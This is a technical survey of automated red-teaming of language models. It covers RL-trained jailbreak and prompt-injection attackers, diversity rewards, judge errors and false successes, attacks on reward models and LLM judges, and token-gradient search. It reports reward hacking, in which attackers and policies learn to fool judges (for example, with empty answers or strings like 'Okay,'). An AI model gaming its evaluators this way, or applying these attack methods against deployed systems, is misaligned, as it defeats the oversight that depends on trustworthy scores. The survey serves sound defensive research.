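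During training, a language model answers the test question about each reply, and its probability of answering "yes" is the reward. For jailbreaks, the researchers average this probability with the score from OpenAI's moderation classifier. An attacker told to elicit instructions for laundering money therefore gets little reward for a reply about stealing cars, and it can't get full reward by returning to one easy topic. The attacker is also rewarded for staying close to an example attack in its instructions, and the example is different for each goal.

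With these changes, the attacker scored well on the usual measures of variety, but Beutel and colleagues noticed that it still relied on a fairly small set of tactics, so they had it write several attacks in a row on the same goal. The attacker sees its earlier attempts, and its reward depends both on success and on how much the new attempt differs from them. The measure of difference removes the part of each embedding that encodes the goal, so it focuses on style and tactics.

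Hong and colleagues' attacker, trained with the novelty bonus, never sees its own history, so it can respond to a falling reward only when training changes its weights. An attacker that reads its past attempts can learn, in general, to try something different, and can keep doing so after training ends. Beutel and colleagues report attacks that were highly effective and considerably more varied than those of earlier general methods, for both prompt injections and jailbreaks.

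### Sampling in proportion to reward

Lee and colleagues took another route in 2024, using a generative flow network (GFlowNet). This method trains a model to produce each output with a probability proportional to some positive score. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, give the loss for a prompt $x$ as

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \big(\log q_\theta(x) + \log Z - \log R(x)\big)^2, \qquad R(x) = q_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

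Here $Z$ is a number learned in training that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The loss is zero when $q_\theta(x) = R(x)/Z$, which is the best attacker under a KL penalty. The GFlowNet therefore has the same target distribution as ordinary training with that penalty, and that distribution is narrow if $\beta$ is small.

GFlowNet training approaches the target differently, by correcting the gap between the attacker's probability of writing a prompt and the probability the formula gives it. Suppose the attacker writes a working prompt 10% of the time and the formula gives it 1%. The error is $\log(0.10/0.01) = \log 10 \approx 2.3$, and the update makes the prompt less likely even though it works. Researchers can compute this error for any prompt, so the attacker can also train on stored successes, including prompts it no longer writes. This should help when an attacker drops a good attack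 through early bad luck.

Neither feature helps with attacks that the attacker has never written. *DiveR-CT* calls this a "chicken and egg" problem, because matching probabilities to rewards gives the attacker no reason to look for new kinds of attack. Yun and colleagues found the same limitation in their GFlowNet attacker, which kept returning to attacks that were easy to find. The three sample prompts they print all ask how to find where someone lives.

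### Making old attacks stop working

To keep the attacks varied, Yun and colleagues pause training at regular intervals and train the target to refuse the attacks found so far. They then reset the attacker to its original weights, clear its stored prompts and restart its training against the hardened target. They save the successful prompts from every round in a separate collection and train a final attacker to imitate all of them. Variety stopped rising after about five rounds. With a 1.5-billion-parameter attacker and target, the extra steps added 1 hour 18 minutes to a training run of 22 hours 34 minutes.

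To test whether the attacks were useful, the researchers collected 1,024 prompts from each method and trained a target to refuse them. They measured how often that target resisted attacks from all the methods. In one experiment, each of four small models trained on attacks found against itself. In another, nine larger models, with three to 70 billion parameters, trained on attacks found against the smallest one. The last column averages the results for the nine models.

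| Source of the training attacks | Attacks resisted, four original targets | Attacks resisted, nine larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model shown five example attacks | 52.3% | 75.3% |
| Model trained to imitate example attacks | 55.8% | 75.6% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 81.5% | 72.7% |
| Reinforcement learning with a novelty reward | 82.9% | 74.4% |
| GFlowNet | 91.0% | 76.6% |
| GFlowNet with a retrained target | 99.7% | 98.6% |

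On the original targets, the attackers trained on a reward supplied much better training data than the untrained model or the imitator. On the larger models, that advantage nearly disappeared except when the target had been changing during the search. The attacker trained with a novelty reward did slightly worse than sampling from an untrained model with examples, and the plain GFlowNet did barely better. These attackers seem to have found weaknesses specific to one small model. But the tests included the new method's own prompts, which probably makes the models trained on them look better than they are.

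A direct test of the two GFlowNet versions gave a similar result. Attacks from the version with a changing target succeeded 31.28% of the time against a model trained on the other version's attacks. In the reverse test, the rate was 0.07%. The paper divides the first rate by the second to claim a gain of more than 400 times, but one or two extra successes can change that ratio greatly because the second rate is so close to zero.

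Yun and colleagues measure variety by harm category because they found that attacks could have high embedding distances and still be concentrated in a few categories. They set the distance between two prompts to 0 if both fall in the same category and 1 otherwise. This measure rewards a spread of topics but doesn't capture whether an attacker uses several tactics on one topic.

Tava's attacker, whose requests were fixed, narrowed to a few framings even while the defender was learning to refuse its attacks. The defender's updates were small, and the attacker kept its weights between rounds instead of starting again. Retraining the target may have worked better for Yun and colleagues because of either difference, or because their attacker could choose new topics.

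### Rewording passes for variety

Embedding distance can be a misleading measure of variety even when no attacker is trained on it. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity between pairs of attacks on 50 harmful requests. With one embedding model and one list of strategies, the average similarity was 0.72 for pairs that shared both request and strategy, 0.65 when only the strategy differed, and 0.35 when only the request differed. Changing the request therefore lowered similarity about five times as much as changing the strategy. Another embedding model and another list of strategies gave the same pattern with smaller gaps. An attacker that picks its own topics can score as highly varied by asking about many things in the same way.

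*PIPETTE* raises a related objection about wording. Wen and colleagues had added diversity rewards to RL-Hammer, based on shared phrases or embedding distance, but the attacker earned them by changing capital letters and wording, or by putting irrelevant text in front of the same attack. PISmith's bonus for varied output shrinks once attacks start succeeding, which is when the attacker begins to repeat itself.

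PIPETTE tested whether this matters by collecting injections with PISmith and RL-Hammer, training a version of the target to resist each collection, and then attacking both versions with methods not used in training. PISmith had broken 68.75% of the training tasks on Qwen3 4B at least once, and RL-Hammer 33.39%. Yet when the target was trained by reinforcement learning, the version trained on PISmith's larger collection was easier to break. The strongest of the three new attacks succeeded against it in 47.5% of cases, compared with 27.5% against the version trained on RL-Hammer's injections.

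### Rewarding new strategies

Song and colleagues train an attacker with GRPO to write a whole conversation in advance, one user message per turn. They add a reward for using strategies that the rest of the group neglects. A language model labels the strategies in each turn from a fixed list. If $p_{i,k}$ is strategy $k$'s share of the labels in attack $i$, and $\bar p_k$ is its average share among the group's effective attacks, the reward is

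$$R_i = -\sum_k p_{i,k}\log \bar p_k + \alpha\sum_k p_{i,k}\log p_{i,k}$$

Suppose a group has four effective attacks, three that use only fictional framing and one that uses only a claim of authority. The two strategies' average shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and the second sum is zero because each attack uses a single strategy. Each fictional-framing attack earns $-\log 0.75 \approx 0.29$, and the authority attack earns $-\log 0.25 \approx 1.39$. With $\alpha = 0.3$, an attack that mixes many strategies loses a little reward.

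This reward doesn't prevent an attacker from reusing one template within a strategy. Song and colleagues therefore also reward attacks whose embeddings are far from those of the rest of the group and a store of earlier attacks. They remove all linear traces of the request from the embeddings before measuring distance. Attacks that the judge rates below a threshold earn neither reward.

The closest comparison is with SEMA, an attacker trained with the same success reward, target and requests but no reward for variety. The researchers trained on 80% of one benchmark, AdvBench, and included those requests when testing on it, so the HarmBench results are a better guide to performance on new requests. The table gives success within ten attempts on 159 HarmBench requests. Crescendo prompts a model that hasn't been trained as an attacker to escalate a conversation gradually, and TROJail is another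 trained attacker.

| Attacker | Llama 3.1 8B (training target) | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5 mini | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 40.9% | 18.2% | 0.316 |
| TROJail | 80.5% | 15.1% | 6.9% | 0.366 |
| SEMA | 98.1% | 24.5% | 23.3% | 0.197 |
| CoFiBreak | 98.1% | 52.8% | 35.2% | 0.363 |

The more varied attacker, CoFiBreak, did no better on its training target but much better on the two models it had never attacked. That makes sense if a narrow attacker specialises in one model's weaknesses. On AdvBench, however, SEMA beat CoFiBreak against GPT-5 mini by 26.9% to 20.0%.

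Song and colleagues then counted strategies using a different list of 397 entries. They drew successful attacks in random order and recorded the running total of different strategies. At the same number of successes, CoFiBreak had used 1.9 times as many strategies as SEMA on GPT-5 mini, 1.6 times as many on Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.0 times as many on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Fictional framing was the most common successful strategy against GPT-5 mini, while requests for step-by-step instructions were the most common against the other two.

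The higher counts may include strategies that did not help an attack succeed, because the reward is designed to let the attacker add a neglected strategy to one turn while keeping the strategy that already works. The number of separate weaknesses that CoFiBreak found may therefore have grown by less than the number of strategies.

PIPETTE doesn't depend on a fixed list. A language model reads each successful injection and describes how it redirects the agent, leaving out details such as email addresses. An algorithm then compresses the descriptions into a dictionary of 32 basic strategies, which it rebuilds every 25 training steps while keeping earlier discoveries. Another model rates how completely the dictionary explains each new injection, and the rating becomes a score from 0 to 1. The coverage reward is

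$$r_{\text{cov}} = r_{\text{attack}} \times (1 - \text{explained})$$

An injection that works by a familiar method earns almost no extra reward for coverage, even if its wording is new, and one that fails earns none.

The table shows the share of training tasks that each attacker broke at least once, and the success rate of the strongest unseen attack after hardening. The researchers hardened the targets either by reinforcement learning or by imitation of correct behaviour.

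| Target and attacker | Training tasks broken | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, RL-Hammer | 33.4% | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, PISmith | 68.8% | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3 4B, PIPETTE | 70.5% | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RL-Hammer | 25.2% | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PISmith | 27.3% | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PIPETTE | 41.1% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

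Training on PIPETTE's injections produced the most robust target in all four comparisons. Irrelevant additions are less likely to distort this test than a count of strategies, because training on them shouldn't protect a target from new attacks. But each rate comes from only 40 cases, so a single case changes it by 2.5 percentage points.

The attackers differed in more than their rewards. PIPETTE tried 12 tasks in each training step and the other two tried four, so over 250 steps PIPETTE visited each task about three times as often. That alone could raise the share of tasks it broke and give the defender a wider range of examples. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown that low coverage is the only reason for the weaker results and haven't checked the rating model against human labels.

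### What variety costs in success

A mixture of equally effective attacks succeeds as often as any one of them, so rewarding variety lowers the success rate only when it pushes the attacker towards weaker attacks.

Song and colleagues tested different weights for their variety rewards on 30 HarmBench requests, with five attempts at each. The attacker broke all 30 requests at a weight of 0.25, 28 at their usual setting of 0.7, and 22 at 1.5. Removing the threshold for effectiveness raised variety from 0.26 to 0.32 on their scale, but lowered success on a single attempt from 66.7% to 41.3%. On the full set of HarmBench requests, CoFiBreak at the usual setting had a single-attempt success rate of 68.6% against the training target, only two points below SEMA's 70.6%.

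A bonus that also rewards failed attacks is likely to lower success more than one that rewards only successful attacks. The bonus for less predictable wording in *Learning to Attack and Defend* lowered success by about ten points and added mostly superficial variety. Hong and colleagues' novelty reward also applied to failed attacks, but it didn't reduce success at the weights they chose, perhaps because their attacker was still far from the best it could do. An attacker that hasn't yet found the strongest attacks can improve by exploring, but exploration can't help much once the attacker succeeds nearly every time.

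CoFiBreak's strategy labels and embeddings cost about \$24 in outside model calls per training run. PIPETTE runs two additional language models during training, one to describe strategies and one to rate them.

### Comparisons with sampling and token search

None of the main evaluations by Hong, Yun or Song and their colleagues, or in PIPETTE, compares the number of distinct failures found by a trained attacker with the number found by plain sampling or repeated token-gradient search. Hong and colleagues included two kinds of sampling from an untrained model, but compared the share of toxic replies and the variety of the text. Yun and colleagues included sampling with examples, but measured how well the resulting attacks hardened a target. Song and colleagues compared CoFiBreak with other trained attackers and with searches by untrained models. PIPETTE leaves out gradient attacks because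 gradients cannot be computed through an agent's tool calls.

The result of such a comparison would depend on what it held equal. Song and colleagues matched attackers by number of successes, which would favor an untrained sampler, since its few successes might nearly all be different. Matching by queries made to the target after training would usually favor a trained attacker, because a much larger share of its attempts succeed. If training queries also counted, a sampler could use the same total number to look for rare successes.

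Token search is also harder to assess for variety, because a language model can't sensibly label the strategy in a string of unrelated tokens. Yun and colleagues compared their two attackers with a test that avoids this problem. They trained a target to refuse one method's attacks, then counted how many of the other method's attacks still worked. The test needs no labels, so it applies equally to readable prompts and gibberish, but they used it only to compare attackers that write ordinary prompts.

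## How often does the attacker fool the judge instead of the target?

Counts of failures include some harmless replies that the judge marked as harmful, because all judges make mistakes and every search method favors replies that score highly. Researchers often measure a judge's error rate on a fixed set of replies. They less often measure how many of an attack's successes are false, which depends on both the judge's errors and how the attack uses the score.

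### False successes under repeated sampling

Suppose a target never fails and a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000. The chance of at least one false success in 1,000 sampled replies is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. A best-of-1,000 test on 100 requests would therefore give a success rate of about 63% against this target.

Real judges make more errors than this on replies that aren't refusals. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels on two sets of replies. One set has 330 replies from GPT-4o mini, none of them refusals, and people labelled 73 as successful jailbreaks. The most accurate judge, JADES, splits a harmful request into sub-questions and scores the reply on each. It wrongly flagged 3.9% of the unsuccessful replies in the GPT-4o mini set and 5.8% in the other. The judge from JailbreakBench, a public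 benchmark, asks a language model for a single verdict. On the GPT-4o mini replies, it had an accuracy of 85.5% and a precision of 64.7%, which implies that it flagged 85 replies, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real successes.

The judge's false alarms and missed successes nearly cancel in a single-attempt success rate, which would be 25.8% by this judge and 22.1% by the human labels. They don't cancel under repeated sampling, because one false alarm is enough to record a success, while a missed success doesn't change the result if the judge catches a later one.

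Most replies from a well-defended target are plain refusals, which judges seldom mistake for compliance. Suppose the target refuses 99% of the time and otherwise gives a vague, useless reply. If the judges never misread a refusal, 1,000 draws per request would produce at least one false success on 69% of requests with the JailbreakBench judge and 32% with JADES. The true shares are probably lower, because a judge's errors, like real successes, are likely to cluster on certain requests.

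False successes also make up a larger share of the total as the target gets safer. If a draw is a real failure with probability $s$ and a false one with probability $f$, the false share is

$$\frac{f}{s+f}$$

If the judge's false-positive rate $f$ is 0.1%, 1 in 11 reported successes is false when the true success rate $s$ is 1%, and 10 in 11 are false when $s$ is 0.01%. In an extreme case, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI reran human-written injections from the 2025 competition on GPT-5.6, and the grader recorded one success, which a person inspected and found to be false.

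Reading the replies the judge flags removes most of its false positives. This takes little work, because a search that stops at its first success leaves only one reply per request to read. Hughes and colleagues read the flagged replies in their best-of-N experiments. If the reader rejects a reply, sampling has to resume for that request, or the corrected success rate will be too low.

### Opening words and harmful replies

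Standard GCG optimises the opening words of the reply without using a judge, so its errors are mostly replies that meet its own objective rather than replies that fool a judge. A competent judge will count a useless answer as a failed attack even if it starts with the wanted opening.

*AdvPrefix* (2024) measures this gap by sorting failed attacks into direct refusals, incomplete answers and answers that are unfaithful to the request. It attributes many of the failures to a badly chosen opening for the target's reply. In one comparison, a different opening brought the success rate against Llama 2 up to 73%, compared with 39% before, and the rate against Llama 3 up to 80%, compared with 70%. The replies also became more detailed and realistic. The older figures for these models therefore understated how well the same search could do with a better objective.

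The gap inflates a success rate only if the judge, like the search, treats any reply without a refusal as harmful. The share of successes that survive a stricter judge varies widely. In Paulus and colleagues' comparison, which included GCG, success rates fell by only 10% to 15%. The translation attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested lost nearly all its successes, but it doesn't optimise anything, so the drop is better evidence about the judge than about token search. Their stricter judge uses a rubric similar to the one in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), which was designed to measure how useful a reply would be to someone with a harmful goal.

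Many GCG suffixes also do more than make the target open its reply with an affirmative phrase. When Ben-Tov and colleagues started the reply with such a phrase themselves, requests with a GCG suffix still succeeded more often than requests followed by a row of exclamation marks.

Token search has the same problem as sampling when the attacker tests many suffixes on each request and keeps any that works. Liao and Sun tested 257 suffixes per request. If a judge wrongly flags one reply in 1,000, that many tests would give each request a 23% chance of a false success.

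### When the judge's verdict is the reward

An attacker trained on the judge's score can learn to produce false successes. Suppose that 0.1% of the starting model's prompts break the target and another 0.1% draw harmless replies that the judge flags. Both kinds earn a reward of 1. Training to the optimum under a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$ would raise the reported success rate from 0.2% to about 98%, and half of those successes would be false. Half of the successes from sampling the untrained model would also be false, but there would be too few of them to matter much in a short test.

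Attacks that fool the judge become more common relative to real ones if they earn the reward more reliably. If they earn it every time and real attacks earn it only 60% of the time, the same formula makes them about 55 times as common as real attacks.

Nasr and colleagues saw a similar problem when they attacked the prompt injection defence StruQ. The attacker had to make the target print a chosen phrase instead of doing its task, and its score measured how likely the target was to produce that phrase. The attacker could write both the phrase and the text around it. It soon learned to repeat a string many times, because language models tend to continue a repeated pattern. This did make the target more likely to echo the string, which raised the score. But echoing a repeated string isn't evidence that the target obeyed a planted instruction, so the high score had little to do with the defence.

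The researchers checked all their attacks by hand to make sure that none relied on flaws in the scoring. Most of the attacks that broke StruQ and similar defences imitated system-level instructions, which is the weakness the test was meant to find. The hand check makes the reported 100% attack success rate on StruQ much more credible than it would be with only the training score as evidence.

During training, OpenAI lets GPT-Red make only small edits to the defender's environment. An attacker that could edit anything there could win by changing parts that no outsider could reach. The judge would be right that the defender failed, but the failure couldn't happen in practice. A mix of programs and language models also rejects attacks that break the rules, for example by ignoring a tool's output format or a length limit, and rejected attacks get zero reward.

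Jailbreak training needed two more filters. One rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation, because the reply would give the user nothing new. The other rejects attacks that don't resemble a plausible conversation. Wallace and colleagues describe the checks as highly effective, based on inspecting examples rather than on a measured error rate.

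### Training a model against a reward model

Other researchers have attacked the judge on purpose. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) attacked reward models, the networks that score replies when developers train an assistant. Their method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B to write bad replies that a reward model scores highly.

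The difficulty is knowing which replies are bad without asking a person. Adv-RM uses a second reward model. If $R_1$ is the score from the model under attack and $R_2$ the score from the second, the attacker's reward for a reply is

$$R_1 - \lambda R_2$$

provided that $R_1$ is above the average for ordinary replies to the same prompt. Otherwise the reward is always lower. The researchers set $\lambda$ between 8 and 12, so the attacker gains most from replies that the second model strongly dislikes.

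The experiments compared Adv-RM with two baselines. TextFooler, a direct search, replaces words in a reply with synonyms to generate dozens of variants and keeps those that raise the target reward model's score most. The other trains a model on the reward model's score alone, for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. People compared pairs of replies without knowing which method had produced them. The table shows how often the reward model preferred a reply that people thought was worse.

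| Reward model | Synonym search | Ordinary training, run too long | Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 19.6% | 20.0% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 13.2% | 23.6% | 83.0% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 17.9% | 17.7% | 78.9% |

Adv-RM found far more errors than direct search, but the direct search used synonym replacement, which is a weak method. Replacing synonyms keeps the meaning of a reply almost unchanged, so it rarely turns a good reply into a bad one. The search also selected variants by the target's score alone, without using a second model's score as Adv-RM does. A search that could rewrite the whole reply, with the same reward as Adv-RM, might have done much better.

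The middle column matters more for trained attackers, since most of them also train on a single judge's score. In a separate experiment, a larger reward model stood in for human judgement. Ordinary training fooled the smaller reward model on 7.6% of test prompts, and on 1.3% under a stricter standard that counted only replies far worse than usual. The over-trained model still generally wrote good replies, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. Adv-RM reached 100% under both standards. With the two reward models weighted equally, its success on training prompts under the strict standard fell from 92.9% to 16.4%. In these experiments, reinforcement learning found serious errors reliably only when the attacker was specifically rewarded for them.

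The errors differed between reward models. Skywork's model gave high scores to replies that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model to long replies with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model to replies without punctuation. Human raters confirmed 83% of the attacks against the 70-billion-parameter model as errors. When language models did the rating instead, DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71% and Llama 405B only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks may have fooled these language models too.

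### Short strings that pass as correct answers

Judges that give a yes-or-no verdict can fail on much simpler inputs. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed. They were training a model to answer questions, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge comparing each answer with the correct one. The model began to write only phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept marking them correct.

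The researchers then submitted ten such strings, including a blank space and a colon, as answers to questions from five benchmarks. On average, Llama 3 70B accepted them as correct 80.6% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4%. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five verdicts didn't reliably help. For Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the rate from 12.6% to 40.4%. All of these judges are at least a year old. Retraining a judge on 20,000 extra examples of empty openings cut the rate to almost zero.

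*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) ran both direct search and reinforcement learning against the same kind of judge. The search builds strings of one to seven tokens from the words that a model considers likely to come next, submits each string in place of an answer, and keeps those that change the verdict from no to yes. For every question in four datasets, at least one string worked against Qwen3-30B. The word "Okay" followed by a comma worked alone for 50% to 87% of wrong answers, depending on the dataset. But the "at least one" figures are best-of-N results, sometimes with hundreds of strings per question. Across the judges, the median string worked 30.3% of the time.

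In the reinforcement learning test, the researchers used GRPO to train a model with half a billion parameters on 500 mathematics problems. Qwen3-30B supplied the reward, and the model was not given any of the search's strings. The judge wrongly accepted an average of 655 of the 8,000 answers in each run. Five of the ten runs collapsed, which the researchers defined as having at least 200 false successes, as did three of ten on a second set of problems. About 88% of all the false successes were empty answers, which the search could not have found because its strings were at least one token long.

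The two methods also disagreed about which judges were weak.

| Judge | Fooled by at least one searched string (MATH benchmark) | GRPO runs that collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 5 of 10 |
| Omni-Judge | 99.4% | None |
| General-Verifier | 0% | 5 of 5 |

Omni-Judge was vulnerable to strings that imitate chat formatting, but the small model never found them. Nearly all the strings found by search failed to fool General-Verifier, but when given an unfinished solution, it sometimes made up the missing answer and approved it. The search strings tried on General-Verifier had all been found on other models, so a search run directly against it might have found more that worked. A handmade imitation of chat formatting fooled it on 32% of the MATH questions.

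Retraining Qwen3-30B on the searched strings protected it from both methods. None of the 20 training runs against the new version collapsed, and the number of accepted empty answers fell from 11,594 to 74.

### Correcting the success rates

Trained attackers are more prone to this problem than sampling or token search, because only training reinforces outputs that the judge wrongly rewards. The problem is worse when real successes are harder to find. In Li and colleagues' runs on MATH, only 52.5% of the answers that Qwen3-30B rewarded were correct when the half-billion-parameter model was being trained. The figure was 85% for a seven-billion-parameter model, which could solve more of the problems. By the same reasoning, a trained attacker should learn to produce false successes most often against the hardest targets, where real successes are rare. The studies above measured this with maths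 answers, and none of them compared false successes for sampling, token search and a trained attacker on the same target.

A judge's average error rate can't correct a trained attacker's results, since that average comes from replies that nobody chose to deceive it. The corrections differ by method:

| Method | Main error in the reported rate | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Too high when $N$ is large and the target is strong | Read each flagged reply and resume sampling after a false one |
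| Token-gradient search | Too low if the opening is badly chosen, too high if the judge only looks for refusals | Choose a better opening and score the complete reply |
| Trained attacker | Too high if the attacker learned the judge's errors | Test with a judge that played no part in training, and read samples |

Fooling the judge distorts the AgentDojo comparisons least, because programs check the agent's actions and a persuasive reply can't satisfy them. AutoInject's advantage over sampling on GPT-5 nano should therefore be real. Jailbreak results are more doubtful when the same classifier supplies both the reward and the final score, as in Tava's experiments.

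A second judge catches errors that only the first makes. The attacks that Bukharin and colleagues found on one reward model transferred weakly or not at all to the others. This was partly by design, because their method, Adv-RM, searched for replies that another model scored low. Zhao and colleagues found that the same strings fooled judges from several developers, so two judges can both count a failed attack as a success.

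## Is training an attacker's weights a stronger or a weaker form of search?

Suppose a direct search and a trained attacker have the same target, goal and amount of computation, and the judge makes no mistakes. The stronger search is the one whose best prompt makes the target fail more often. The two may also reach different kinds of prompts, so that each finds failures the other would miss.

Published comparisons rarely meet these conditions. For example, Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computation because they wanted to know whether they could break each defence, rather than how much work it took.

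### Three differences between the methods

Nasr and colleagues treat gradient attacks, reinforcement learning, text search and human red teaming as versions of one loop, in which the attacker tries an attack, gets feedback and tries again. The methods differ in what the attacker changes, what signal guides the change, and what objective the signal measures.

| Method | What changes | Signal | Objective |
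|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Tokens of one prompt | Gradients through the target and the loss of each candidate | An affirmative opening |
| Evolutionary search | Text of one prompt | A score and the target's output | The failure itself |
| AdvPrompter | The attacker's weights | The target's output probabilities | Compliance and readable text |
| RL-Hammer | The attacker's weights | Pass or fail on two targets | The failure itself |

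A comparison of GCG with RL-Hammer changes all three at once, so it can't show whether training the weights caused the difference in results. AutoInject's lead over GCG on Qwen3 4B has the same problem.

Chen and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of training the weights. They sampled from the same small model with and without GRPO training, and when GRPO used only pass-or-fail rewards, its gain on GPT-5 nano could be due to chance. They also ran a search that swaps tokens at random, which used the same reward as the full AutoInject and did much worse. But the trained model writes fluent text, so the two methods also differed greatly in which prompts they were likely to try from the start.

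### A reinforcement learning objective inside token search

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, kept token search and replaced its objective. Standard GCG looks for a suffix that makes one fixed opening likely. Their version looks for a prompt $x$ that maximises the expected harmfulness of whatever the target replies:

$$\max_x\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(y)\big]$$

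Here $r(y)$ is a judge's score between 0 and 1. If the score equals the probability that the reply is harmful, the search maximises the chance of a harmful reply. The gradient comes from the same identity that trains an attacker:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[r(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x)\big]$$

Reinforcement learning takes the gradient with respect to the attacker's weights, while token-gradient search keeps every weight fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the prompt's tokens.

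Each step of the search uses up to four replies: a standard affirmative opening that the target extends, one random reply, the target's most likely reply, and the most likely harmful reply so far, if there is one. The judge scores the replies, and each reply's weight is its score minus the average of the others' scores. If three replies score 0.9, 0 and 0, their weights are 0.9, −0.45 and −0.45, ignoring a small constant that Geisler and colleagues add for stability. The search then favours tokens that make the first reply more likely and the other two less likely. The remaining steps mostly follow standard GCG.

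Token search also had the cold-start problem once it relied on a judge, because the scores were nearly always close to 0 or 1 and a well-trained target rarely gives a harmful reply at the start of the search. The affirmative opening gave the search an initial objective, and the judge also scored the first 20, 40 and 80 tokens of each reply, so a harmful beginning raised the score.

The researchers made the same change to projected gradient descent (PGD), which adjusts continuous blends of tokens and then converts them to real tokens. The table gives success rates on 200 HarmBench requests.

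| Target | GCG, fixed opening | GCG, judged replies | PGD, fixed opening | PGD, judged replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

The new objective raised GCG's success rate in every comparison and doubled it on Llama 3. Against a version of Llama 3 hardened with Circuit Breakers, the rate rose from 2% to 23%. It reached 50% when the search started from harmful replies that earlier attacks had elicited from the unhardened model, although that figure covers only requests on which those attacks had worked.

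The modified GCG used the same HarmBench judge for its reward and for the final score, so some of its gain could come from false successes. The modified PGD used a different judge during the search and still improved on all five targets. Judge errors are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain, unless the two judges make the same errors.

Geisler and colleagues also tested the gradient and the objective separately. They generated candidate replacements at random, with the old gradient, or with the new one, and then picked the best candidate by either the old objective or the new one. Random replacements did worst under both objectives, so the gradients helped somewhat. But random replacements selected by the new objective beat standard GCG by a wide margin, and the old gradient worked about as well as the new one when candidates were selected by the new objective. So on Llama 3, a better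 objective mattered more than the gradient. The random version still needed the target's output probabilities to compare candidates, so it doesn't show what an attacker with text-only access could do.

The search succeeded much more often when it kept a harmful reply that had turned up by chance. Using only the affirmative opening and a random reply, it succeeded on 34% of requests against Llama 3. Adding the stored harmful reply raised this to 56%, and adding the target's most likely reply raised it to 73%. In one run, a random reply was harmful at step 7, and by step 17 the target's most likely reply was harmful too. The original opening then became less likely again. The search had reached a harmful reply by a different route, building on an early success much as GRPO builds on the first prompts that succeed.

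Generating and judging replies adds computation to each step. In a test by Geisler and colleagues on 50 requests, the new attacks still beat standard GCG on Llama 3 for most running times, even though standard GCG ran for 5,000 steps instead of 500.

These results weaken any claim that trained attackers beat token search because they train weights. Part of their advantage over standard GCG may come from rewarding the failure itself, which token search can also do. The comparisons of trained attackers with GCG did not include this stronger version, token search that rewards the failure itself.

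### How far each search can reach

A trained attacker learns from the prompts it writes, so its success depends on what the starting model is likely to write. Suppose one exploit works on every goal, and the starting model writes it once in 1,000 tries. RL-Hammer's training generates about 99,000 prompts, so the exploit would turn up about 99 times even if the attacker never improved, which is plenty for GRPO to amplify it to near certainty. If the starting model writes the exploit once in $10^{12}$ tries, the chance that it turns up at all is about one in ten million.

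A KL penalty also limits how much training can raise a prompt's probability. With a reward of 0 or 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the best possible attacker can make a prompt at most about 22,000 times as likely as it was at the start, even if it can examine every prompt. That takes the first exploit from 0.1% to about 96% of the attacker's prompts, but the second only to about two in 100 million.

Token-gradient search can reach strings that no language model would write. GCG makes 500 replacements in a twenty-token suffix, enough to change every token 25 times. But it needs the loss to fall along the way. It failed on about two-thirds of HarmBench's requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, and Liao and Sun's generator later succeeded on some requests where GCG had failed.

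Each method also misses things that the other finds easily. In the random-token task in *Claudini*, an instruction to repeat the target output would have worked, and a language model would probably try that almost immediately. Among the coding agents, only GPT-5.5 used this shortcut. In real attacks, reinforcement learning and GCG did about equally well against the defence RPO, but the reinforcement learning attack that Nasr and colleagues print is a fluent request for help with a spy thriller.

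Training can get past its starting point if it earns partial rewards. Imagine that the one-in-$10^{12}$ exploit combines four features, such as a particular framing or format, and that the starting model uses each one independently in one prompt out of 1,000. If $p_i$ is the chance of feature $i$, finding all four together by luck takes about

$$\prod_{i=1}^{4}\frac{1}{p_i} = 10^{12}$$

attempts. If each feature raises the reward by itself, the attacker can learn the first one, make it common, and then look for the second among prompts that already have the first. Finding each feature in turn takes about

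$$\sum_{i=1}^{4}\frac{1}{p_i} = 4{,}000$$

attempts, plus whatever training needs to make each feature common. The saving disappears if a prompt earns nothing until it has all four features.

The sequence of targets in *Climbing the Hill* works on this principle. Training on GPT-5.6 Luna as an intermediate target let the attacker learn to break GPT-5.6 Terra, which it rarely managed without that step. The sudden jump on Data Sentinel also came after the attacker had found a few prompts that partly worked.

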